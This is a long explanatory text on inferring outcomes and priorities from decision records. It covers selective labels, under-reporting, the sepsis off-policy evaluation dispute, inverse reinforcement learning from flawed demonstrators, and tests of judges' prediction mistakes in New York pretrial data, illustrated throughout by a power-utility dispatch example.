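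The researchers then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's.

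The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together with the researchers, it tried an outcome that combined health and cost. This reduced the measured bias by 84% without changing the training method. A utility could make a similar correction by counting homes instead of calls, because it already knows how many homes each line serves.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

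Some outcomes are missing from a log because of the decisions it records. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, which researchers call selective labels. If a judge releases 70% of defendants and a tenth of those miss their court date, the rate if all defendants were released could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the detained defendants would have missed theirs.

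*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes the probability designers want, P(Y = 1 | X), from the one they get by training on observed outcomes, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). The first is the probability of an outcome given someone's recorded features. The second is that probability among people for whom the human made the decision that reveals the outcome. The two are the same if the decision depended only on the recorded features, but they can differ if it also depended on something unrecorded, such as whether the judge noticed a defendant's family in court.

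Child welfare agencies have the same difficulty. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that an agency observes some outcomes, such as a child's placement in foster care, only in the cases its staff chose to investigate. The decision to investigate can also change the outcome, since an investigation may lead to a placement. A model trained on such records therefore learns about the agency's decisions as well as about the children.

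The 2018 work on expert consistency suggests using the human decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If experts nearly always make the same choice in a certain kind of case, analysts can treat that agreement as evidence about the outcome that wasn't observed. This would work well for the utility if its log had a hospital column, but badly if dispatchers always put a poor village last out of shared habit, so someone has to judge whether the agreement comes from expertise.

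*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calculates ranges for cases in which a judge or another decision-maker saw information missing from the data. It gives a single answer only under the stronger assumptions that, among people with the same recorded features, those with missing outcomes resemble those with observed ones, and that everyone had a real chance of either decision.

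### Who reports a problem

A log based on residents' reports leaves out the problems nobody reports. Cities in North America let residents report problems such as potholes and fallen trees by phone, often on the number 311, or online. If a neighbourhood sends in few reports, the city can't easily tell whether the neighbourhood has few problems or its residents seldom report them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate the two by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists. The number of further reports before the city inspects it then shows how readily people there report such things. If reports arrive at random at a constant average rate λ, the estimate of that rate is

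λ̂ = (number of repeat reports) / (time observed after the first report),

added up over all incidents of the same type. The average delay between an incident and its first report is 1/λ.

Suppose that two hours always pass between the first call and the end of the first repair in both districts. The nine further calls in A then come at a rate of 4.5 an hour, and the five in B at 2.5 an hour. At these rates, an outage in A lasts about 13 minutes on average before anyone calls, and one in B lasts 24 minutes. If the utility's log starts each outage at the first call, it also makes B's outages look shorter than they are.

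Liu and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported similar incidents three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents. People also reported hazards faster than minor problems, which suggests that the method measures real differences in reporting speed. The researchers also checked the method using storms, because they knew roughly when trees had fallen. The same question applies to repair requests to electric utilities, including in Tallahassee, Florida.

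The method has no data on incidents that nobody reports. It also assumes that people keep reporting at the same rate after the first report, although some may stop if they think a neighbour has already called. But it needs only records that many cities already keep, and the parks department has begun to use the estimates in its operations.

### The dispute over sepsis treatment

The best-known argument over whether such evaluations can be trusted concerns the treatment of sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* presented a policy that recommends a combination of doses every four hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on patients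 at one teaching hospital, with a reward for survival after 90 days, and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

Weighted importance sampling put the value of the learned policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' policy at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Patients whose doses had matched the recommendations also had the lowest death rate. These results seemed to show that the system would save lives.

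Earlier that year, Gottesman and colleagues had described problems with both kinds of evidence. The group, which included Komorowski and Celi, trained a similar policy on data from the same hospital. The test set had 3,855 patients, but doctors had treated an average of only 25 exactly as the policy recommended. The importance-sampling estimates depended on those 25, whose average stay was 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

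One estimator gave the highest value to a policy of never treating anyone. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors counted towards that estimate, and they tended to be less ill. The death rates were no more reliable as evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found that patients also did best when their doses were close to those of a policy that chose at random or one that never treated anyone. Doctors give sicker patients larger doses, which was enough to produce this pattern.

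In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the published system, partly because a zero-drug policy scored higher than the doctors in most of its evaluations. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this score came from the healthiest patients, and that their own policy differed greatly by recommending more vasopressors than doctors gave. They had also excluded rare actions, and in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

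The reply explains the zero-drug result, but it also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients it leaves in the calculation. A policy that recommends more drugs could still benefit from a subtler form of this selection. The 5% threshold also still allows large weights. An action that doctors took 5% of the time has a weight of 20 if the new policy always takes it, and two such actions in a row have a combined weight of 400.

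Jeter and colleagues also wanted the system to give more weight to low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen long-term survival, and that survival is what matters to patients. This is a good reason not to reward the measurement that is easiest to collect. But survival is observed only once, after many decisions, so the effect of each dose is harder to estimate. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that evaluation from records was very difficult, and wrote that their system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

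### Clinical evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test most treatment policies on historical records. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, finds that testing on live patients is rarely feasible because of the risk, and that evaluation methods remain inconsistent across studies.

Many studies now use fitted Q evaluation. The analyst trains a model to predict the total reward that will follow each action if the new policy makes all the later decisions. The model learns the value of an action from the reward that came next plus its own prediction of the later reward under the new policy. This avoids multiplying weights over long sequences, but the result depends on how well the model predicts outcomes for actions that doctors rarely took. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, combines fitted Q evaluation with a doubly robust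 estimator. To make the estimated values easier to interpret, it links them to the death rates observed under the doctors' policy, but that link might not hold for a new policy.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) describes a promising result that disappeared. The data cover 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, and the learned policy chooses drugs to prevent blood clots. Importance sampling was useless because its effective sample was only 0.21% of the records. Fitted Q evaluation suggested that the policy was slightly better than the doctors', by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for patients who got worse soon after admission, the estimated advantage grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

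Rhee then checked this result with an E-value, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value was about 18, so only a factor very strongly linked to both could explain away this result. But the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291) when Rhee used a model to predict each patient's early deterioration and final outcome from their condition before treatment, then subtracted those predictions from the actual values.

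Subtracting a prediction based only on a patient's initial condition lowers the true value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change the true difference between two policies. The fall in the estimate suggests that the evaluation had credited the learned policy with differences in how ill patients were initially. An E-value doesn't test for this, because the severity of the illness was already in the data. The result comes from one registry, and Rhee estimates that the adjustment may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but the estimate fell by much more than a quarter. Rhee also found that three highly cited studies, including the 2018 sepsis study, had not reported a check by fitted Q evaluation.

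Policies with different goals are also hard to compare. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains each policy on a different reward, so it can't rank them by value. At the utility, a policy trained on calls closed and one trained to start in B would each score higher on its own measure. The sepsis study instead uses a regression that includes several factors to test whether patients did worse when doctors departed from each policy's recommendations. It presents the results as associations, not as proof that a policy is better, which is sensible given what Gottesman and colleagues found about such comparisons.

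*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the four-hour step used in the 2018 study. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites two more papers from 2026 on timing, one on misaligned time steps in sepsis treatment and the other on the risks of resampling clinical records. If a log groups everything that happened in four hours into one row, an analyst may not be able to tell whether a drug came before or after a drop in blood pressure.

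*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses past records to estimate the value of AI-recommended treatments, both overall and by case complexity. It also gives critical care physicians AI advice on sepsis cases and scores their choices against experts' ratings of the possible treatments. It then compares how often the physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following the advice. An estimate from a log usually assumes that everyone will follow the new policy, but people in a hospital or a dispatch room can overrule it, and the results will depend on when they do.

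## Inferring objectives from flawed demonstrators

A utility can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer a better reward from its dispatchers' choices, instead of picking an outcome to score, such as calls closed. It might then train a system on the inferred reward, or just examine it to learn what the dispatchers favoured. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes these uses. A system that only has to imitate the dispatchers can do well with a reward that doesn't match anyone's priorities, but learning the dispatchers' priorities requires the correct reward.

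### From choice rates to preferences

An analyst can't infer a goal from behaviour without assuming something about how goals lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model. One standard choice is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people usually take the better action but sometimes don't, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

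P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)).

Q(s, a) is again the total reward if all later choices are the best ones, and the sum runs over the available actions a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost never makes a mistake when β is very high.

For a single choice between two districts, Q is just the reward. Dividing one probability by the other removes the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

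ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β (R_A − R_B).

The dispatchers chose A 800 times and B 200 times, so β(R_A − R_B) is ln 4, or about 1.39. Their preference for A, R_A − R_B, is therefore 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.35 if β is 4. A strong preference pursued carelessly produces the same choices as a weak one pursued carefully, so we can infer only the product of β and the preference from the log. This is the formula for penalised learning in reverse, with β in place of 1/λ, which is why the hidden advantage of A at λ = 1 was also 1.39.

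The unknown β cancels when an analyst compares two preferences of the same people. Suppose the utility also recorded choices between two faults in the same district, one affecting 200 homes and the other 100, and dispatchers chose the larger one first 16 times out of 17. At β = 1, the extra 100 homes are worth ln 16, or 2.77, which is twice the preference for A. If the value of a repair rises in proportion to the number of homes, the dispatchers valued a repair in A as much as one in B that affected 50 more homes, whatever β is. Residents of B could understand and dispute that figure much more easily than the weights of a neural network.

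The figure may still be wrong if the log lacks a column. In the hospital version of the example, an analyst who has the hospital column finds an even split between the districts in the 400 cases without a hospital. The odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the inferred preference between the districts is zero. With 200 choices each way, the margin of error is about ±0.2 at β = 1, so the analyst could miss a slight preference for either district. In the other 600 cases the dispatchers always chose A, so the model's fit keeps improving as the reward for serving the hospital increases without limit. The analyst has to impose a limit, and the inferred importance of the hospital partly depends on the limit chosen. Without the column, the same calculation gives a preference of 1.39 for A that no dispatcher had.

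Changing the behavioural model can also change the inferred preference. If we assume, as some methods do, that people always act optimally, the 200 starts in B imply that B was as good as A, and the preference is zero even without the hospital column. The third standard model assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, and for a single choice it gives the same formula as the Boltzmann model. An analyst using only textbook assumptions could therefore report a preference of either 1.39 or zero from the same 1,000 rows.

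### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about people's preferences without assuming how rational they are. They split a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including knowledge, skill, habits and errors. The person's policy is then π = p(R), and the observer has to work back from π to R. To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

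Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best policy unchanged. When two rewards agree in one environment, an observer can often tell them apart by watching an optimal person in others. Neither point helps here, because the observer has already seen all the behaviour there is.

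Acting on such an inference can also lose much of the available reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about agents that know nothing about the reward they should pursue. For any policy such an agent follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. In the two-district example, the safest policy for such an agent is an even split, which loses half of what is at stake whichever district should come first.

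At the utility, for example, the dispatchers who value every home equally always choose A because they overestimate repair times in B. Other dispatchers might know that every repair takes one hour but count an hour without power in A as equal to an hour and a half in B. For them, starting in A leads to 100 × 1.5 + 200 = 350 weighted hours without power, and starting in B leads to 100 + 200 × 1.5 = 400, so they always choose A too. The logs are therefore identical whether dispatchers choose A because of a mistaken estimate or an unjust preference.

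The difference matters once the utility builds a system to maximize one group's reward. With the first group's reward and the correct repair times, the system rates both districts equally, so the utility could have it alternate between them. With the second group's reward, it sends the crew to A every time.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann found that some of the most absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Scientists usually prefer simple explanations to avoid ones that seem contrived, such as a planner that ignores its own reward, but this preference does not reliably exclude absurd explanations of behaviour. The table describes three of them.

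| Planner | Reward | What the dispatcher would be like | What a system pursuing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the logged policy, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit | Have no reason to prefer any action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the dispatcher took, 0 for the others | Wanted to do exactly what they did, every time | Copy the dispatcher |
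| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the dispatcher took, 0 for the others | Always did what they least wanted to do | Avoid everything the dispatcher did |

The argument that the pairs in the table are simple has two steps. First, for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, a few lines of code can apply the planner to the reward and print the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. Second, a few more lines can turn the policy into any pair in the table, so each of these pairs is at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that fits.

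The true pair is probably longer, because it has to specify which of a person's choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was, as well as what the choices were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would need many such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so the behaviour alone can't supply the extra information. The claim that the true pair is longer is a conjecture supported by argument, while the simplicity of the absurd pairs is a theorem.

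Even if an analyst found a rule that excluded all three, another pair would remain, in which the sign of the true reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before it starts planning. This pair produces the same behaviour as the true one, and its program is longer by about two minus signs. For the just dispatchers, it describes people who want homes to stay dark for as long as possible and are very bad at achieving it. A system that pursued the reversed reward competently would keep the power off.

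These theorems assume a programming language in which the extra lines are short. Designing a language in which the true pair is a single character would require already knowing the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

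### Evidence from outside the log

People successfully infer one another's goals every day, using much more than behaviour. They ask questions, know what people usually want, and have some idea of how others think. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this kind of evidence in an example about poker.

In a poker game, Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he does hold them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could see Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which motive she has, because she would either estimate her chances from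 the cards and call if they are good, or estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they are bad. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could watch Alice play a hand knowing Bob's cards. But they argue that interpreting her play would already require large assumptions, for example that people who know the facts act on their goals. They call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely, and observation alone can't establish them. They think people often agree about each other's motives because people share these assumptions.

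The reply is correct, but it undermines ordinary inference less than it might seem to. If dispatchers stop favouring A once they learn the true repair times, most people would conclude that the dispatchers had been mistaken. A sceptic could answer that the dispatchers still prefer A and changed their decisions only because they knew someone was checking. The utility could check later whether they had gone back to favouring A, but the sceptic could explain away that result too. The theorem shows that some assumption is always necessary, not that all possible assumptions are equally doubtful.

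Choosing an assumption is harder when the question is injustice, because the same decisions can look unjust if we assume the dispatchers are competent, or mistaken if we assume they are fair. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes competence, so it tends to interpret a demonstrator's errors as preferences.

### How accurate the behavioural model has to be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines mathematically whether it is enough for the necessary assumptions to be roughly correct. It measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank the possible policies. This distance, written d^STARC, is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

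An error in β is harmless by this measure because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, just as the preference for A in the example is positive whether β is 1 or 4. But this holds only if the utility uses the inferred reward alone. If the utility also includes a separate reward of 1 for starting in B, the preference for A outweighs it when β is 1 (1.39) but not when β is 4 (0.35), so which district comes first depends on the assumed β. The result also assumes that one β applies to every situation. If dispatchers are more careless at night, their choices will be closer to even, and an analyst who uses a single β will infer that they care less about everything at night.

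Errors in other parts of the model are more serious. One is the discount rate γ, a number below 1 that sets how much less a person values a reward for each step of delay. Let f_γ be a behavioural model, meaning a function that turns each reward into a policy, for a person with discount rate γ. Skalse and Abate call one model f ε-robust to misspecification with another model g if four conditions hold:

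1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), that distance is also at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are different models.

The first condition is the important one. It means that an analyst who believes f when the truth is g will still infer a reward within ε of the true one. Their theorem on the discount rate is as follows:

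Let f_γ be invariant to potential shaping with γ, and let γ₁ ≠ γ₂. Then for all non-trivial transitions τ, every discount γ₃ and every ε < 0.5, f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂, as measured by d^STARC with τ and γ₃.

The transitions τ describe how actions lead from one situation to the next, and they are non-trivial if the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one situation. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation. All three standard behavioural models are invariant to potential shaping, so the theorem applies to each, however small the gap between γ₁ and γ₂.

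Suppose a crew can drive straight to a fault or stop at a depot on the way, and the analyst assumes a discount factor γ of 0.90. The analyst could take any reward that fits the log, add 900 points for driving to the depot, and deduct 1,000 for leaving it. The deduction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 900 and cancels the addition, and the new reward fits the log exactly as well as the old one. But if the dispatchers' real discount factor is 0.89, the deduction is worth only 890, and the detour gains 10 points. If driving straight was better by less than 10 points under the old reward, the detour is better under the new one. Increasing the addition and deduction in the same proportion would reverse larger margins.

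Skalse and Abate prove a parallel result for errors about the transitions. In their example, an agent moves around a grid. If the floor is slippery, a step to the right can also carry the agent diagonally up or down. One reward gives a point for any move to the right, while another deducts a point for a straight move and gives two points for a diagonal one. On the slippery floor, where the three moves are equally likely, both rewards average one point per step to the right, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

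The mistaken dispatchers are a simple case of this problem. They planned with a repair time of two hours in B, and an analyst who assumes they used the true time of one hour will infer a preference for A that they didn't have.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. At β = 1, someone with a preference of 0.01 for A chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the same preference for B chooses A 49.75% of the time. These rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but nobody could tell them apart from a realistic log. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this isn't very worrying in itself, since few people have such faint preferences. However, they prove that setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't solve the problem, because most of a large reward can consist of amounts that cancel out and don't affect behaviour.

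These theorems all describe the worst case, in which one badly chosen pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail. A utility could exclude rewards that give 900 points for visiting a depot, but it would have to be sure that the true reward wasn't among them. There is also some practical evidence that better models help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

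### Unskilled and unjust demonstrators

A demonstrator can be flawed because they are unskilled and fall short of an acceptable goal, or because they are unjust and pursue a goal that gives certain people less weight than they deserve. An unjust demonstrator may be very skilled.

The utility can infer what the dispatchers were trying to do and build a system that does it better, which helps if the dispatchers are unskilled but makes matters worse if they are unjust. Dispatchers with an unjust preference of 1.39 for A and β = 1 choose A 80% of the time. A more reliable system with the same preference and β = 4 chooses A 99.6% of the time, so B almost never comes first.

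Research on flawed demonstrators rarely makes this distinction. It usually measures how far people fall short of a "true reward", which in a simulation is whatever the researchers programmed. Storm repairs have no programmed reward, so a utility that adopts one of these methods has to judge what the true reward is, which the researchers could take as given.

### Learning how people err

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to learn people's errors from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with walls. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. The researchers trained a neural network, which served as the planner, to reproduce the demonstrators' moves while also inferring their rewards.

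Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar grids, and either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the demonstrator's goals are known in some of the grids. To use the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to plan well and then let it adapt to the demonstrator.

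Systems that pursued the resulting rewards earned 86% of the maximum on average, and 90% when the goals in most of the grids were known. With the same kind of network, assuming that demonstrators are optimal gave 67%, and the Boltzmann model gave 80%. When the researchers left out the initial training in good planning, the figure fell to 3%. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. In new grids, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version with initial training. So the model that best predicts people's actions can still be almost useless for inferring what they want.

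The network's imprecise planning by itself reduced the reward. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need a compromise between learning everything and assuming a particular bias.

A utility could try the version with known goals on choices between faults in the same district, where everyone agrees that restoring more homes should come first. This would show how careless or hurried the dispatchers are. It wouldn't reveal their false belief that repairs in B take twice as long, because doubling every repair time in B doesn't change the best order within B. The method would then treat the choices between districts that this belief causes as evidence of a preference for A.

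### Ranking the demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ask for something extra: a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. They then look for a reward that gives higher totals to the better ones. If G_i and G_j are the total rewards of two demonstrations, the model is

P(j ranks above i) = exp(G_j) / (exp(G_i) + exp(G_j)).

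This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to the person who ranks the demonstrations rather than the person who gave them. The learner can infer from the ranking what makes one attempt better than another, and extrapolate to behaviour better than any of the demonstrations. In tests on video games and simulated robots, the trained systems often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A ranking also rules out the zero reward, which is consistent with any behaviour, because it would give every attempt the same score.

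The method relies on the ranking to reflect the right goal. In the robot tests, the researchers ranked the attempts by the true score. At the utility, supervisors might do the ranking, and if they shared the dispatchers' preference, they would put the storms with the most starts in A at the top. The learner would extrapolate from that ranking and always start in A, even if no dispatcher always did. But if a panel with residents of both districts ranked the same storms fairly, its ranking could correct an unjust practice as well as an unskilled one.

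### Estimating each person's expertise

If the log names the dispatcher behind each choice, an analyst can estimate how good each one is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give demonstrator i two numbers or sets of numbers: a precision β_i, and a deviation ε_i between what this person pursues and the true reward R. For a single choice, the model is

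P_i(a) ∝ exp(β_i (R(a) + ε_i(a))).

The method estimates R, the precisions and the deviations together by finding the values that make all the demonstrators' choices most probable. In simulated grids, it performed 30% better on average than a standard method that treats all demonstrations as coming from one expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove that the standard method does only as well as the average demonstrator.

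The deviation could represent either an unjust preference or a misunderstanding, so in principle this model covers both kinds of flaw. But the choices reveal only the sum R + ε_i, so a model with no shared reward, in which each person has a completely separate goal, fits just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large deviations in the practical version of their method, but they don't guarantee that it finds the true reward.

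Suppose that four dispatchers prefer A by 1.4, a fifth has no preference, and all five have a precision of 1. With a penalty on squared deviations, the best estimate of the shared reward is their average preference, 1.12 for A. Each of the four then deviates from it by 0.28 and the fifth by 1.12, so the only dispatcher who treats the districts equally appears to be the least accurate. In the grid tests, the researchers drew the deviations at random around zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators, but a prejudice that a whole office shares does not.

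### Combining limits on error

A method from 2026 avoids assuming any particular pattern of mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for an upper limit ε_k on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible result. They then keep every reward that is consistent with all the limits:

{R : max over π of V_R(π) − V_R(π_k) ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k}.

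V_R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns under R, with rewards scaled to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards will be close to the right ones if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the best policy. They also prove that this can happen even when every demonstrator is poor, as long as each wrong reward violates the limit for at least one of them.

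In one experiment, 20 demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each of them knew about only one. The truly best policy fell short by 0.39 under the reward inferred from one demonstrator, and by 0.04 under the reward inferred from all 20. With a standard method, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators usually took the long way round. Their ignorance was easy to correct because each of them knew something the others didn't, whereas dispatchers who all favour A have no such differences to combine.

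The method also depends on the limits being true, and Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as adjustable settings if nobody knows them. In the two-district example, suppose the right reward is 1 for starting in B and 0 for starting in A. The dispatchers start in B 20% of the time, so on average they fall 0.8 short of the best result. If the utility declares that they are within 0.1 of the best result, it excludes the right reward and every other reward that favours B by more than 0.125, but still allows rewards that favour A by up to 0.5. To keep the right reward, the utility would have to set the limit to at least 0.8, which means accepting in advance that its dispatchers might choose the wrong district 80% of the time.

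Many rewards usually remain, and Kim and colleagues choose the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a much worse baseline policy. If there is no natural baseline, they suggest a random one, which in this example is an even split between the districts. With a limit of 0.1, they would select a reward of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, the strongest preference for A within the limit. Raising the limit to 0.8 brings the right reward back into the set, but they would then select 1 for A and 0 for B.

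Users can build a judgement about fairness into the method, because Kim and colleagues let them add constraints on which of two policies is better. If the utility adds the constraint that an even split is at least as good as what its dispatchers did, every reward that favours A is ruled out, and the same rule selects equal rewards for the two districts. The 1,000 choices are the same as before, so the change comes entirely from the added constraint.

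## Priorities recovered from the records of judges, planners and clinicians

Behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, so researchers who study real decisions have to add an assumption or a second source of data. They have done this with the records of judges, police officers, factory planners and doctors. In each case they learned something definite, but usually not a full list of priorities.

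### Decisions that no preference can explain

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will return to court. Some judges mind a missed court date more than others, and all of them notice things in the courtroom that go unrecorded. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any combination of preferences and unrecorded information could explain a particular judge's decisions if the judge's beliefs were accurate. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

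A judge with accurate beliefs releases a defendant if the risk of a missed court date is below some threshold, which depends on how the judge weighs missed dates against unnecessary detentions. Everyone the judge releases is below the threshold, and everyone the judge detains is above it. The averages must then follow the same order:

max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁).

Here x₀ is the set of features that may affect the judge's preferences, such as race, and x₁ is the set that matters only as signs of risk, such as earlier missed dates. μ₁ is the share of released defendants who miss court, and μ̄₀ is the highest possible share of detained defendants who would have missed court if released. The maximum and minimum run over x₁, so the test compares only defendants with the same x₀. Unrecorded signs of risk cannot explain a violation, because a judge who used them well would still pass the test.

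Nobody observes whether detained defendants would have come back to court, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. Comparing judges helps put a limit on how many would have missed court. New York's courts assign cases within a given courtroom and shift more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants with short records, and 15 of them miss court. The ten detained defendants could add at most ten more, so at most 25 of the 100 would miss court if all were released. A strict judge releases 50 of 100 similar defendants, and five miss court. At most 20 of the 50 defendants this judge detains, or 40%, would therefore have missed court if released.

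Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants with long records, 45% of whom miss court. The judge could reduce missed court dates without jailing more people by detaining a few of these defendants and releasing the same number with short records. No view about how much worse one error is than the other justifies the original decisions.

This conclusion assumes that the length of a record matters to the judge only as a sign of risk. Rambachan proves that if the judge's preferences may depend on every recorded feature, some preference will fit practically any set of decisions. The test also cannot rule anything out without a limit on what detained defendants would have done if released, since the judge might have foreseen everything perfectly. To decide which features the preferences may depend on, researchers can follow earlier studies, rely on legal or social norms about what should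 matter, or try several lists and see whether the answer changes.

### Pretrial release in New York City

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Their main sample has 569,265 cases with Black or white defendants, decided by 265 judges. They tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who together decided 243,118. They sorted the cases into ten groups by predicted risk, using a model trained on defendants released by other judges.

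| Features that may enter preferences | Judges who fail the test | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction accounts for judges who fail by chance when researchers test 25 of them. Between five and eight judges still fail, depending on the list of features. This is a lower bound, because the limits on what detained defendants would have done are so wide that the test can miss many mistakes. More judges fail when their preferences are also allowed to depend on the charge, which is surprising because a more flexible preference should explain more decisions. The increase probably arises because each list of features groups the cases differently, so the tests are not strictly comparable.

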